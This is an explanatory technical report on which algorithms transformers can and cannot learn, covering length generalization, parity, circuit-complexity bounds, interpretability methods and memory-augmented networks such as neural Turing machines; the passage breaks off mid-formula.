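# Which algorithms transformers can learn, and how they work inside compared with networks that have external memory

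## What it means for a network to learn an algorithm

An algorithm is a finite list of steps that gives the right output for every input of a given kind, however long the input is. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, rather than a list of steps. Training changes the weights little by little until the network's outputs match a set of examples. It is easiest to study whether the trained network has learned an algorithm on algorithmic tasks, such as reversing a string or sorting or adding numbers. In these tasks, a short program can compute the correct output. This report compares transformers, the design behind current language models, with networks that read and write a separate memory.

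Suppose two learners can both reverse any string of a's and b's up to 40 symbols long. The first uses a table of 820 entries that lists, for each length from 1 to 40, which input position supplies each output position. The second uses a stack. It puts each symbol on top as it arrives and, once the input ends, takes symbols off the top until none are left. Both learners give the same answers for all of the roughly 2.2 trillion strings within the limit, so testing their answers on those strings can't show which method a learner uses. The stack method still works on a string of 41 symbols, but the first learner fails because its table has no entries for that length.

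A network shows length generalization when it stays correct on inputs longer than any in its training examples. In *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (2022), Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues trained networks on strings of 1 to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of 41 to 500. A high score on such a test is strong evidence that the network has learned a general rule, but not proof, because the test also covers a limited range of lengths. The training examples alone don't determine which rule a network learns, just as the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 can continue in infinitely many ways. The rule also depends on the network's design, training method and starting weights, which together make up its inductive bias.

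Davidovich and Ringel (2026), in *Algorithmic Task Capture, Computational Complexity, and Inductive Bias of Infinite Transformers*, formally define what it means for a transformer to learn an algorithm. A transformer captures a task if, for any small error rate δ, it can train on a finite number of examples up to some size T₀ and then handle every larger size T with probability above 1 − δ, after at most C·log(T/T₀) further examples. Each doubling of the size therefore raises this limit by the same number of examples. They allow the extra examples because even a correct procedure may need slight recalibration on longer inputs. If the limit grew much faster, the network might be learning the task again.

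### How the networks process a sequence

A transformer works on tokens, which in these tasks are usually single symbols or numbers. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and a position encoding supplies a signal for where the token stands. The vectors then pass through a fixed number of layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe the running vector at each position as a residual stream, to which every component adds its output. Leaving aside some rescaling, one layer does this to the stream h:

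h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Attention moves information between positions. An attention head computes a query, a key and a value vector at every position. The score of position j as seen from position i is the dot product of i's query with j's key, divided by a constant. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

weight(i, j) = exp(score(i, j)) / Σₖ exp(score(i, k))

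The head then mixes all the value vectors in these proportions and adds the result to position i. In most language models, a mask restricts the mix to vectors from position i and earlier positions. The MLP is a small network that transforms each position separately.

Parity is the task of deciding whether a string contains an even number of 1s. Suppose an attention head gives every position the same weight and each value is the bit itself. On 1011000 the head outputs 3/7, the fraction of 1s, and the MLP has to turn that fraction into the answer "odd". In a string of n symbols, changing one bit shifts the fraction by only 1/n but flips the answer. As strings get longer, the MLP in this setup therefore has to switch between "odd" and "even" over ever smaller changes in its input.

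A transformer without position encodings defines a function on sequences of any length with the same weights, as Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) point out in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*. One of their tasks is counting, where a model given 2 and 5 must output 2, 3, 4, 5 and then stop. One rule for this task is to look up the two endpoints and the latest number, stop if the latest number equals the upper endpoint, and otherwise output the next number. The rule is the same for any length, and a transformer trained on counts of up to 50 numbers was nearly perfect on counts of 100.

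Two things hinder transformers on inputs longer than those in training. The number of layers is fixed, so a longer input gets no more sequential steps unless the model writes intermediate tokens. Position encodings also take values at length 150 that never occurred in training at length 40. Delétang and colleagues suspect that these unfamiliar values caused many of the failures they saw. In a transformer trained to reverse sequences, first-layer activations at length 50 resembled those at length 40, but at length 150 they looked completely different.

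A recurrent network takes one token at a time and keeps a single state vector, which it updates by the same function at each step: new state = f(old state, token). Parity suits it well because the network needs only one bit of state, which it flips at every 1. The number of steps grows with the input, but the size of the state does not. To reverse a string, the network would have to fit the whole string into this fixed-size state.

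A memory-augmented network gets the storage it lacks from an external memory, such as a stack, a tape, or a matrix of slots as in neural Turing machines. At each step a controller, often a recurrent network, decides what to read from and write to this memory. Training adjusts each weight according to how a slight change in it would affect the error, but a slight change usually has no effect on an all-or-nothing choice between adding an entry and removing one. The stack network that Delétang and colleagues tested therefore carries out a weighted mix of adding, removing and doing nothing, and training can adjust the proportions.

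In 1956 the linguist Noam Chomsky ranked formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow fixed rules, by the kind of grammar that generates them. Each rank in this Chomsky hierarchy corresponds to a machine with a finite set of internal states and a particular kind of memory. Delétang and colleagues sorted their tasks by which of these machines each one requires.

| Machine | Memory besides its internal states | Class | Example task |
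|---|---|---|---|
| Finite automaton | None | Regular | Parity |
| Stack machine (pushdown automaton) | A stack, with only the top entry in reach | Context-free | Reversing a string |
| Tape machine (linear bounded automaton) | A tape of limited length, with every entry in reach | Context-sensitive | Writing a string out twice |

Each machine in the table can do everything the ones above it can. With an unlimited tape, the last one becomes a Turing machine, which can run any algorithm. However, the hierarchy describes machines that process a string step by step, while a transformer processes all positions in parallel, so the order of difficulty may not be the same for transformers.

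### Expressible, learnable, and correct at greater lengths

Parity is in the lowest class of the Chomsky hierarchy, but transformers still have trouble with it. Explaining why requires separating three questions that are often confused because the word "can" is used for all of them.

A task is expressible if some setting of the weights solves it, whether or not training finds that setting. In *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026) proved that no one-layer transformer computes parity at all lengths and that two layers are the minimum. The proof uses the number of single-bit flips that change the answer, averaged over all strings of length n. This average is n for parity, because every flip changes the answer, but it grows barely faster than √n for any function a one-layer transformer computes. Earlier constructions with two or three layers relied on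 idealizations, such as position encodings that depend on the total length of the input. Kozachinskiy and colleagues give a four-layer construction that avoids these idealizations, so parity is expressible at modest depth.

An algorithm is learnable if training arrives at weights that implement it. Training moves the weights in small steps that reduce the error. Hahn and Rofin (2024) proved in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* that transformers whose output depends on many input bits sit at isolated points in the space of weights. On long inputs, a tiny random change to the weights of such a transformer usually yields a different and much less sensitive function. The low-error region around a parity solution is therefore very narrow, and it shrinks as the strings get longer. Hahn and Rofin note that recurrent networks don't have this difficulty with parity.

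Even when training succeeds, the solution may work only at the lengths used in training. INDEX, the task of returning the symbol at a given position k, shows this more clearly than parity does. In *Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers*, Zhu and Chiang (2026) trained one-layer transformers on INDEX with strings of up to 51 symbols. Transformers can express this task, and the networks learned it at those lengths. At ten times the length, their accuracy averaged about 60%, compared with 50% for guessing.

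Zhu and Chiang trace the failure to the attention scores, which must peak at position k for every possible k. Small errors in the weights shift the peak by amounts that grow with k and k², so an error too small to matter at position 40 can make the head attend to the wrong symbol at position 400. They also calculated what fraction of weight settings within fixed bounds solves every input of length n. For INDEX, the fraction shrinks in proportion to 1/n³. For the task of returning the first symbol, it does not shrink, and networks trained on that task were still perfect at ten times the training length. When Zhu and Chiang changed the design so that the k² error no longer grew with length, the fraction for INDEX shrank only in proportion to 1/n, and accuracy rose to 85%. The fraction doesn't always predict generalization, however. On the task of deciding whether 1s outnumber 0s, a variant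 whose fraction shrinks faster generalized just as well.

### Looking inside a trained network

Tests on longer inputs can show that a network's procedure breaks down, but they do not identify the procedure. To identify it, researchers examine the network's activations, the numbers it computes while producing an output.

The table and the pile have a real counterpart in sorting. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers to sort lists of 16 different integers, changing only the random starting weights from run to run. All of the networks they compared sorted perfectly at the training length. They then removed (ablated) the second attention layer from each network. Some networks still sorted perfectly, while the accuracy of others fell to almost zero. The networks that depended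 on both layers could, when intact, also sort longer lists nearly perfectly, but those that used only one layer could not.

Single-layer solutions, unlike two-layer ones, fail on runs of consecutive integers, which are rare in a random list of 16 but become common as lists grow. A short list of consecutive integers would also have exposed this failure, though not that of the reversal table, but random testing rarely produces such a list. A small change in the starting weights was enough to change which solution training reached. When both layers started at the same scale, 26% of runs ended in the two-layer solution, and starting the second layer's weights 30% larger raised that to 100%. Using a second layer is not always better, since the single-layer solutions were the ones that generalized when the task was to find the smallest number in a list.

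Ablation tests whether a component is necessary. Activation patching is a finer tool, in which the researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies one activation from the first run into the second, and lets the second run continue. For parity, the inputs might be 1011, which has an odd number of 1s, and 1010, which has an even number. If the copied activation changes the answer on 1010 from even to odd, the output depends on that activation. To test whether a group of components is sufficient, the researcher can replace everything outside the group with activations from another input and check whether the behaviour survives. Barez and colleagues warn that both tests can miss components that matter, because large networks often compute the same thing in several ways. Removing one set of components may then change nothing, even if the network normally uses it.

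Linear probes take less work but are easier to misread. A probe is a weighted sum of activations, fitted to predict some quantity, such as the number of 1s in the input so far. A good fit shows that the quantity can be predicted from the activations, but not that later layers use it. The quantity may be left over from an earlier step, or the probe may be using something else that varies with it. As a partial safeguard, researchers can fit the same kind of probe to random labels. If it does nearly as well on those, the original probe's success is weak evidence about the network.

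In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) studied a small transformer trained on sequences from a known random process with three hidden states. The best possible prediction of the next symbol depends on the probabilities of those states given the symbols so far. An ordinary least-squares probe recovered these probabilities almost exactly from the network's activations, but pushing the activations along the probe's directions barely changed the network's predictions.

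The arithmetic of least squares explains how this can happen. Suppose the activations are split into uncorrelated directions. The probe's weight on each direction is then

weight = covariance with the target / variance of the direction

When the activations hardly vary along a direction, the denominator is tiny, so even slight accidental covariance produces an enormous weight, whether or not the network uses that direction. Ridge regression, which penalizes large weights, adds a constant to the denominator and so shrinks the weights in these directions. When the penalty was chosen by its effect on interventions, the ridge probe predicted the probabilities about forty times less accurately than the ordinary probe, but steering along it brought the network's output about a hundred times closer to the correct value. The same contrast appeared, less sharply, in the language model Llama-2-7B when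 the probes predicted people's years of birth.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports similar evidence from language models that judge statements true or false. Many of the features a probe relied on did not drive the model's answer, although a smaller set influenced both the probe's output and the answer.

A probe can still tell researchers where to intervene. In amnesic probing they subtract from an activation h its component along the probe's direction w,

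h̃ = h − (h·w / |w|²) w

and run the rest of the network on what remains. If performance drops, the removed information mattered, provided that the subtraction did not damage anything else. If performance holds, the question stays open, since the network may keep the same information in another place.

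## Neural Turing machines: a memory that a network can read and write (from 2014)

A recurrent network's state vector has a fixed size, and the number of weights grows with the square of its length. In *Neural Turing Machines* (2014), Graves, Wayne and Danihelka attached a separate memory to the network. This memory is a matrix whose rows, or cells, each hold a vector, and adding cells does not add weights.

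An ordinary computer reads one memory address at a time. This choice is all-or-nothing, so gradual training can't improve it. The neural Turing machine therefore reads from and writes to all memory cells at once, to different degrees. For each read or write head, these degrees are weights that add up to 1, and together they are called the head's focus. A sharp focus puts nearly all the weight on one cell.

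### How a head finds its cell

At each step the controller receives the current input and what the heads read at the previous step. For each head it then produces a key vector k, a key strength β, a gate g, a set of shift weights s and an exponent γ. Four operations turn these into the head's new focus.

Content addressing compares the key with the vector M(i) in every cell. The measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles:

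sim(k, M(i)) = k·M(i) / (|k| |M(i)|)

content(i) = exp(β · sim(k, M(i))) / Σⱼ exp(β · sim(k, M(j)))

This is the same softmax as in a transformer's attention head, with cells in place of positions. The strength β controls how much of the weight goes to the best match. If three cells have similarities of 1, 0.5 and 0, a β of 1 gives them weights of about 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19, while a β of 10 gives the best match more than 0.99.

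Interpolation mixes this result with the head's focus from the previous step:

mixed(i) = g · content(i) + (1 − g) · previous(i)

When g is 0, the head ignores the contents of memory and continues from its previous position. Copying random data requires this because one random vector contains no information about which vector comes next.

The shift then moves the focus along the memory. The shift weights say how much of it should move one cell back, stay, or move one cell forward, and the last cell connects to the first in a circle:

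shifted(i) = Σⱼ mixed(j) · s(i − j)

Suppose a memory has four cells, the gate is 0 and the head's previous focus is (0, 1, 0, 0). If the controller gives a weight of 0.9 to moving right and 0.1 to staying, the new focus is (0, 0.1, 0.9, 0), with most of the weight on the third cell and a tenth still on the second.

Sharpening repairs most of this damage by raising each weight to the power γ and rescaling the results to add up to 1:

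focus(i) = shifted(i)^γ / Σⱼ shifted(j)^γ

With γ = 2, the weights 0.1 and 0.9 become 0.01 and 0.81. Dividing by their sum, 0.82, gives a focus of about (0, 0.012, 0.988, 0).

Without sharpening, the blur builds up. After ten such shifts along a longer memory, the intended cell has only 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, of the weight, and the cell before it has 0.39. After twenty shifts, the intended cell has 0.12. If the head sharpens with γ = 2 after every shift, the intended cell keeps about 0.98 of the weight, no matter how many shifts it makes.

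Once a head has its focus w, reading returns the weighted average of the cells:

r = Σᵢ w(i) · M(i)

Writing takes two steps. The controller supplies an erase vector e, with entries between 0 and 1, and an add vector a. Each entry of e acts on the matching entry of the cell:

M′(i) = M(i) · (1 − w(i) · e)

M″(i) = M′(i) + w(i) · a

If w(i) is 1 and every entry of e is 1, the new vector replaces the old one. With the focus from the example, 1.2% of the old content survives in the intended cell. The neighbouring cell loses 1.2% of its content and gains 1.2% of the new vector. These formulas are all smooth, so training can trace an error in the output back through every read and write to the weights that caused it.

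### The five tasks of 2014

Graves and colleagues compared the neural Turing machine with an LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network whose gates control what its state keeps. They gave the machine 128 memory cells and tried two controllers, an LSTM and a feedforward network, which has no state of its own.

In the copy task, the network receives a series of random 8-bit vectors and must then output them in the same order. In repeat copy, it also receives a number and must output the series that many times, followed by an end marker. In associative recall, it sees a list of items, then one of those items again, and must output the item that came after it in the list. In the dynamic n-gram task, it predicts each bit of a random sequence. The chance of a 1 depends on the previous five bits, according to probabilities that are new for every sequence. In priority sort, it receives vectors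 that each have a random priority and must output them in order of priority.

| Task | Training inputs | Test inputs | Neural Turing machine | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 1 to 20 vectors | Up to 120 vectors | Very few errors up to 50, more at 120 | Deteriorates quickly beyond 20 |
| Repeat copy | 1 to 10 vectors, 1 to 10 repeats | Double the length or double the repeats | Almost perfect on longer series, misplaces the end marker with more repeats | Fails on both |
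| Associative recall | 2 to 6 items | Up to 15 items | Nearly perfect up to 12 items | Much worse on longer lists |
| Dynamic n-grams | 200 bits | 200 bits | Slightly short of the best possible prediction | Slightly worse |
| Priority sort | 20 vectors, of which it returns the top 16 | Same size | Low error | Substantially higher error |

The copy result is the best known of the five. On the sequence of 120 vectors, the network output one vector twice, so everything after it came one place late. This output would score zero on exact match, which counts an output as right only if every token is right, although the network had nearly the right procedure. Graves and colleagues showed individual examples of longer copies rather than reporting accuracy over many sequences, so the result gives little evidence of how often such errors occur. The LSTM failed even though it had far more weights, about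 1.35 million against 17,162 for the neural Turing machine with a feedforward controller.

Both networks solved the repeat copy task perfectly within the training range. Beyond that range, the neural Turing machine could repeat a series more than ten times, but after the eleventh repeat it output the end marker every time. Graves and colleagues suspected that the format of the repeat count caused this error, because the network received the count as a single scaled number.

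The difference in learning speed was largest for associative recall. The neural Turing machine came close to zero error within about 30,000 training sequences, while the LSTM had not reached zero after a million.

For the n-gram task there is a formula for the best possible prediction. If N₁ ones and N₀ zeros have so far followed the same five bits, the probability that the next bit is 1 is

(N₁ + ½) / (N₁ + N₀ + 1)

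The neural Turing machine came close to this but never reached it. Neither this task nor priority sort included tests on longer inputs, so the results show what the network could learn but not whether it generalized to other lengths.

### Stacks, pointers and links between cells

Later designs changed how the controller finds its data. Joulin and Mikolov (2015), in *Inferring Algorithmic Patterns with Stack-Augmented Recurrent Nets*, did away with addresses and gave a recurrent network several stacks, each holding single numbers. At every step the controller assigns weights to pushing, popping and doing nothing, and these add up to 1. The top of the stack then becomes

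top′ = push · new value + pop · second entry + no-op · top

and the entries below move up or down in the same proportions. The stack can grow as deep as the input requires.

Joulin and Mikolov trained their stack network to predict sequences such as aⁿbⁿ, a number of a's followed by the same number of b's, with n below 20, and tested it up to n = 60. The network predicted every length correctly for four of five such patterns. On the fifth, aⁿbᵐcⁿ⁺ᵐ, it predicted only 43% of lengths correctly, because small errors from partial pushes and pops added up. When they rounded the controller's choices at test time, so that it fully pushed or fully popped, accuracy rose to 100%.

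The stack network had no clear advantage in counting, since an LSTM also scored 100% on three of the patterns, and Joulin and Mikolov expected it to reach 100% on the rest with more tuning. The networks differed more clearly when they had to memorize a string and output it in reverse, because only the stack network generalized to longer strings. A stack is less suited to copying a string in its original order, which requires reading the bottom entry first.

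Kurach, Andrychowicz and Sutskever (2015), in *Neural Random-Access Machines*, built a network around pointers, which are numbers that give the address of a memory cell. It has a few registers, each holding a probability distribution over whole numbers. The controller can operate on these numbers only by connecting registers to 14 fixed modules, such as "add 1", "less than", "read" and "write". If a register puts 90% probability on address 3 and 10% on address 4, "add 1" shifts those probabilities to addresses 4 and 5. Stepping through memory this way doesn't spread the probability over more addresses, although the controller can still spread it by feeding a module a weighted mix of registers.

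This network trained on arrays of at most 15 or 20 elements, then looked up, incremented, copied, reversed and swapped elements without error in arrays of up to 50. It still made no errors when Kurach and colleagues replaced every soft choice with its most likely option. They then checked the resulting circuits for copying and incrementing by hand and found that they work at any length, given enough steps. On four harder tasks, including searching a linked list and merging two sorted arrays, the same replacement raised the error to 70% or more, so the networks relied on their soft choices for those tasks.

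The most elaborate successor to the neural Turing machine was the differentiable neural computer, which Graves, Wayne and colleagues (2016) designed to fix three weaknesses, as described in *Hybrid computing using a neural network with dynamic external memory*. The neural Turing machine had no safeguard against overwriting older blocks of data with new ones, could not free memory cells it no longer needed, and lost the order of its writes whenever the write head jumped to another part of the memory.

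To deal with overwriting and reuse, the differentiable neural computer keeps a usage value between 0 and 1 for each cell. Writing to a cell raises its usage, and after a read the controller can lower it again. The network ranks the cells from least to most used, with usages u₁, u₂, u₃ and so on, and offers them for writing with the weights

1 − u₁, (1 − u₂) · u₁, (1 − u₃) · u₁ · u₂, …

If three cells have usages of 0.1, 0.9 and 1, their weights are 0.9, 0.01 and 0, so new data goes almost entirely to the emptiest cell, wherever it is in memory.

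A link matrix L records the order of writing. Its entry L(i, j) is close to 1 if the network wrote to cell i directly after cell j. At each write the matrix changes to

L′(i, j) = (1 − w(i) − w(j)) · L(i, j) + w(i) · p(j)

where w is the current write focus and p marks the cell written last. The first term fades old links to and from the cell in use, and the second adds the new link. Multiplying L by a read head's focus moves the head to whatever the network wrote next, even if that is at the other end of the memory. The controller decides how far each read head follows the links forwards, follows them backwards or searches by content.

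Graves and colleagues trained the network on random graphs, presented as a shuffled list of connections, and then tested it on part of the London Underground map without retraining. Given a starting station and seven lines to take in turn, it named all the stations along the way in 98.8% of cases. It found a shortest route of four steps in 55.3% of cases. On a family tree, it answered 81.8% of questions about four-step relations such as "maternal great uncle". The best LSTM they found reached 37% on the easiest lesson of the route-following task after almost two million examples.

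These results show that the network could apply a learned procedure to a graph it wasn't trained on, but not that each part of the memory worked as intended. In *Improving Differentiable Neural Computers Through Memory Masking, De-allocation, and Link Distribution Sharpness* (2019), Csordás and Schmidhuber examined the network's activations and found three faults.

One problem was in the search by content. Suppose the network marks the start of a sequence with a 1 in the first entry of a cell and fills the other 15 entries with data, each 1 or −1. When it later searches for the mark alone, the cosine similarity is only 1/4, because the denominator includes the length of the whole cell. The stored data therefore makes the cell harder to find. Csordás and Schmidhuber let the controller mask the unknown entries, which raises the similarity in this example to 1.

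The other faults concerned freed cells and links. Freeing a cell lowered its usage but left its contents in place, so a search could still find outdated data. Csordás and Schmidhuber made the network wipe freed cells. The links also blurred a little with every write, and following several in a row compounded the blur, as repeated shifts did in the neural Turing machine. They applied that machine's remedy, which sharpens the weights by raising them to a power and rescaling them. With both changes, the network made no errors on a long repeated-copy task that the original could not learn. The changes also reduced the average error by 43% on bAbI, a set of simple questions about short stories, though sharpening made associative recall worse.

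### Why these networks lost ground

Other researchers found the neural Turing machine hard to reproduce. Graves and colleagues had published no code and had not specified several details, such as the memory's initial contents. Collier and Beel (2018), in *Implementing Neural Turing Machines*, found seven public implementations. Users of three reported that training sometimes failed because the gradients, which are used to adjust the weights, became NaN ("not a number"), the result of an undefined calculation.

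Sharpening is one source of such errors. Suppose a head spreads its focus evenly over 128 cells, giving each a weight of about 0.008, and the controller sets γ to 30. Each weight then becomes about 10⁻⁶³, too small for the usual 32-bit number format, so the computer rounds it to zero. The formula then divides zero by zero. *Parallelizable Neural Turing Machines* (Faria and Candido Junior, 2026) avoids this by calculating with logarithms. Collier and Beel had instead limited the controller's outputs to a fixed range.

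Collier and Beel also compared three ways of setting the memory's initial values. With random values, which five of the seven public versions used, the network did not learn to copy in the time allowed. With every entry set to 10⁻⁶, it learned to copy about 3.5 times faster than with starting values learned during training. The constant was also fastest on repeat copy and associative recall, by factors between 1.15 and 5.3. They tested only at the training lengths, so their results cover the speed and reliability of learning but not generalization.

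Even when a design can work, successful training depends heavily on the random seed, which determines the starting weights. With the best settings they found for the neural random-access machine, Kurach and colleagues reached zero error with about 11% of seeds, and with only about 1% when they didn't add random noise to the gradients. They also capped very large gradients, started with easy examples, and rewarded the controller early in training for spreading its choices, so that it would not settle on one cell too soon. For the differentiable neural computer, Graves and colleagues said that gradually increasing the difficulty was essential in every experiment except bAbI.

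Better engineering has only partly solved this problem. Faria and Candido Junior trained their stabilized neural Turing machine on six tasks, including parity and reversal, with inputs of up to 40 symbols and ten random seeds per task. They then tested it on inputs of 41 to 120 symbols. Every task had at least one run with perfect accuracy, but only 35% of all runs were perfect. Average accuracy was 97%, so most of the other runs came close.

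Networks without an external memory can depend on the seed just as much. In *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms* (2015), Kaiser and Sutskever described a network that updates a grid of numbers in parallel. After training on numbers of up to 20 bits, their best model multiplied 2,000-bit numbers without error, but usually only a few of the 729 models in each search generalized that far. They gave the stack network the same number of attempts at addition, and its best run was perfect at 20 bits, 88% correct at 100 and never correct at 200. Transformers vary too, as the two competing sorting solutions showed, so sensitivity to the seed is probably not the main reason they overtook memory-augmented networks.

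Speed is a stronger explanation. In a neural Turing machine, the controller's input at each step includes what the heads read at the previous step, and the controller's earlier outputs affect what is in memory to be read. A sequence of 1,000 tokens therefore takes 1,000 sequential rounds of computation, even in training, when the whole sequence is available from the start. A transformer with 12 layers needs only 12 rounds in training, because each layer processes all positions at once. Transformers could therefore make much better use of parallel hardware, which made training on large amounts of text practical.

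Kaiser and Sutskever raised this objection in 2015, two years before the first transformer. They added that the long chain of steps also makes training harder, and that a soft focus has to process the entire memory at every step. The differentiable neural computer adds to this computation with its link matrix, which has an entry for every pair of cells. The matrix has about 262,000 entries with 512 cells, the most that Graves and colleagues needed, and would have a trillion with a million cells, a size they thought real data might require. They found that keeping only the strongest links worked about as well with much less computation. Such savings shorten each step, but the steps still have to run in order unless the controller stops depending on what the heads read, as in the parallel version that Faria and Candido Junior built.

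## What a transformer of fixed depth can and cannot compute (from 2020)

A transformer's fixed number of layers makes it fast to train but also limits how much sequential work it can do in one pass. From 2020 on, researchers worked out which tasks this limit prevents it from doing, starting with parity.

### How much one symbol can matter

*Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (Hahn, 2019; journal version 2020) first considers a simplified transformer with hard attention, in which each head copies from the single highest-scoring position instead of mixing all positions. No such transformer computes parity at all input lengths. The proof fixes a small share of the input symbols so that first-layer heads attend to them. Every first-layer vector then depends on only a few of the remaining free symbols. Repeating this for each layer leaves an output that depends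 on at most c free symbols, where c does not grow with the input. On a long enough string, some free symbols therefore do not affect the output, even though flipping any one of them changes the parity.

The argument applies only to tasks where no small set of symbols can determine the answer. It doesn't apply to checking that a string consists only of 1s, because a single 0 determines the answer, and a hard-attention head can attend to a 0 if there is one.

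Real transformers use soft attention, a weighted average computed with softmax. Hahn proved a weaker result for these, assuming that a small change in the input to any of the network's functions causes at most a proportionally small change in its output. Changing one symbol then moves the final vector by at most a constant divided by the string's length n. The network may still classify every string correctly, but its confidence falls towards chance as strings get longer. In a recurrent network, one flipped bit can change the whole state at any length.

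Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, built a two-layer transformer by hand that computes parity at every length. It adds a start token at position 0, so n here counts the symbols plus one. The position encoding supplies i/n and a value that alternates between even and odd positions. The network then works in three steps:

1. A first-layer head gives every position the same weight and obtains k/n, where k is the number of 1s.
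2. The MLP at each position i compares i/n with k/n. It outputs 1/n if i = k and 0 otherwise, which marks the position whose number equals the count.
3. Two second-layer heads carry this mark to the start token. One favours odd positions and adds what it finds, and the other favours even positions and subtracts.

The result s is positive if position k is odd and negative if it is even. When n is even, its size is

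|s| = 2 tanh(c) / n²

where c is a positive constant. The string 1011000 has three 1s, so the mark falls on position 3 and the answer is "odd". With c = 1, the network gives this answer a probability of 0.506. For a string of 999 symbols with an odd count, the probability would be about 0.5000004. Chiang and Cholak ran the network on strings of up to 1,000 symbols, and it made no errors, but it was barely more confident than a coin toss.

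They restored the confidence with layer normalization, the rescaling step in most transformers, which divides a vector's entries by their standard deviation. It turns the pair (s, −s) into (1, −1) for any positive s, however small. This operation isn't smooth in the way Hahn's proof requires, so the 1/n bound doesn't apply. But in practice, software adds a small constant such as 10⁻⁵ to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. With that constant, an s of 0.024 still becomes 0.99, but an s of 0.0000015 becomes only 0.0005, so confidence again falls as the input gets longer.

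Chiang and Cholak trained a transformer with the same number of layers and heads and the same position encodings as the hand-built network, but it did not learn parity under any of the many other settings they tried. They also varied the weight that scales k/n in the hand-built network, and the error rose and fell rapidly. For example, if this weight is 1.002 instead of 1, the mark for a string with 500 ones lands on position 501, and the network gives the opposite answer.

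Hahn and Rofin traced the brittleness of all parity solutions to layer normalization. As strings get longer, either the weights or the factor by which layer normalization magnifies small differences has to grow, and a small change to the weights usually disrupts this magnification. They trained transformers on one string length at a time, from 4 to 30, and then added noise to the weights. The damage grew steadily with length for parity, but was orders of magnitude smaller and hardly grew when the task was to decide whether 1s outnumber 0s.

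Training can therefore find parity solutions for short strings of a fixed length. Hahn and Rofin's theorem describes the parameter settings near a solution in the limit of very long inputs. It doesn't cover the path that training takes, so it explains why parity is hard to learn but doesn't prove that training must fail.

### The TC0 bound

A fixed-depth transformer can compute parity with the right weights, but training rarely finds them. For some other tasks, no weights work if certain conjectures about circuits hold.

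A Boolean circuit passes bits through a network of gates. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate if at least one is, and a threshold gate if the number of 1s reaches a set value. The depth of the circuit is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. TC0 contains the problems that threshold circuits can solve with constant depth and a number of gates that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length n. AC0 is the smaller class of problems that circuits can solve within the same limits using only AND, OR and NOT gates.

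Parity is in TC0 but not in AC0. The string 1011000 has three 1s, so the threshold gates for "at least one", "at least two" and "at least three" output 1, and the gates for higher counts output 0. A second layer adds the outputs of the odd-numbered gates and subtracts those of the even-numbered ones. The result is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, which means the number of 1s is odd.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that constant-depth threshold circuits can simulate any transformer with logarithmic precision, meaning that its numbers have at most a constant times log n bits for an input of length n. This is enough for one position to store the address of another, but not for one vector to store a whole long input. All positions in a layer work in parallel, and threshold circuits can do the arithmetic in constant depth, so a fixed number of layers takes constant depth overall.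 The circuits are also uniform, meaning that one simple procedure generates them for all input lengths. Without that condition, a family of circuits could have built-in answers to unsolvable problems.

No such transformer can solve every system of linear equations in one pass if TC0 is smaller than P, the class of problems that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time. The bound concerns exact solutions on sufficiently long inputs, so a large transformer may still solve all the cases that matter in practice. It also doesn't cover a model that reads its own output back, as in chain of thought. Merrill and Sabharwal speculated that any design as parallel as the transformer will have similar limits.

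### Shuffling five objects

In the S5 problem, each input token rearranges a row of five cups, and the task is to give their final order. There are only 5! = 120 possible orders, so a machine with 120 states can track any number of rearrangements. S5 is therefore in the lowest class of the Chomsky hierarchy, as is parity.

Parity reduces to a count because the order of the bits doesn't matter. With shuffles, changing the order can change the result. If three cups start as ABC, swapping the first two and then the last two gives BCA, while doing the same swaps in the opposite order gives CAB.

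Constant-depth threshold circuits can follow shuffles of up to four objects, even when the order of the shuffles affects the result, so order alone does not make the problem hard. In 1986 David Barrington proved that shuffles of five objects can encode any logical formula. To compute "x and y" with two shuffles, a and b, one applies a if x holds and b if y holds, then undoes a if x holds and undoes b if y holds. The objects return to their original order unless both conditions hold, in which case they can end up in a new order. With five objects, one can choose a and b so that the combined shuffle can itself replace a or b in a larger formula. With four or fewer, repeated nesting eventually leaves only the shuffle that changes nothing.

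NC1 is the class of problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve with a depth proportional to log n. Barrington's method translates all of them into S5, so if constant-depth threshold circuits could solve S5, they could solve everything in NC1, and TC0 would equal NC1. Researchers believe, but have not proved, that the two classes differ, so they believe that S5 is outside TC0. This is also why Hahn's result on soft attention covers only confidence, since a proof that such transformers cannot evaluate every logical formula would separate TC0 from NC1.

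Whether TC0 differs from NC1 appears to be still open. Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, treated the separation as a conjecture in April 2026. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reported that AI systems had proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP, and refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but did not mention TC0 and NC1. Many theorists had relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so the widely held belief that TC0 differs from NC1 could also be wrong.

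### What a little more depth adds

Grouping a series of shuffles differently does not change the result, as long as their order stays the same. A network can therefore combine neighbouring shuffles in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. This takes 10 rounds for 1,024 shuffles and 20 for about a million.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, proved that transformers can use this method for S5 and every other regular language if their depth grows with log n. One construction repeats a block of eight layers log₂ n times, rounded up, and adds nine final layers, with the same weights for every input length. Another has separate weights for each layer and needs only

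4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers

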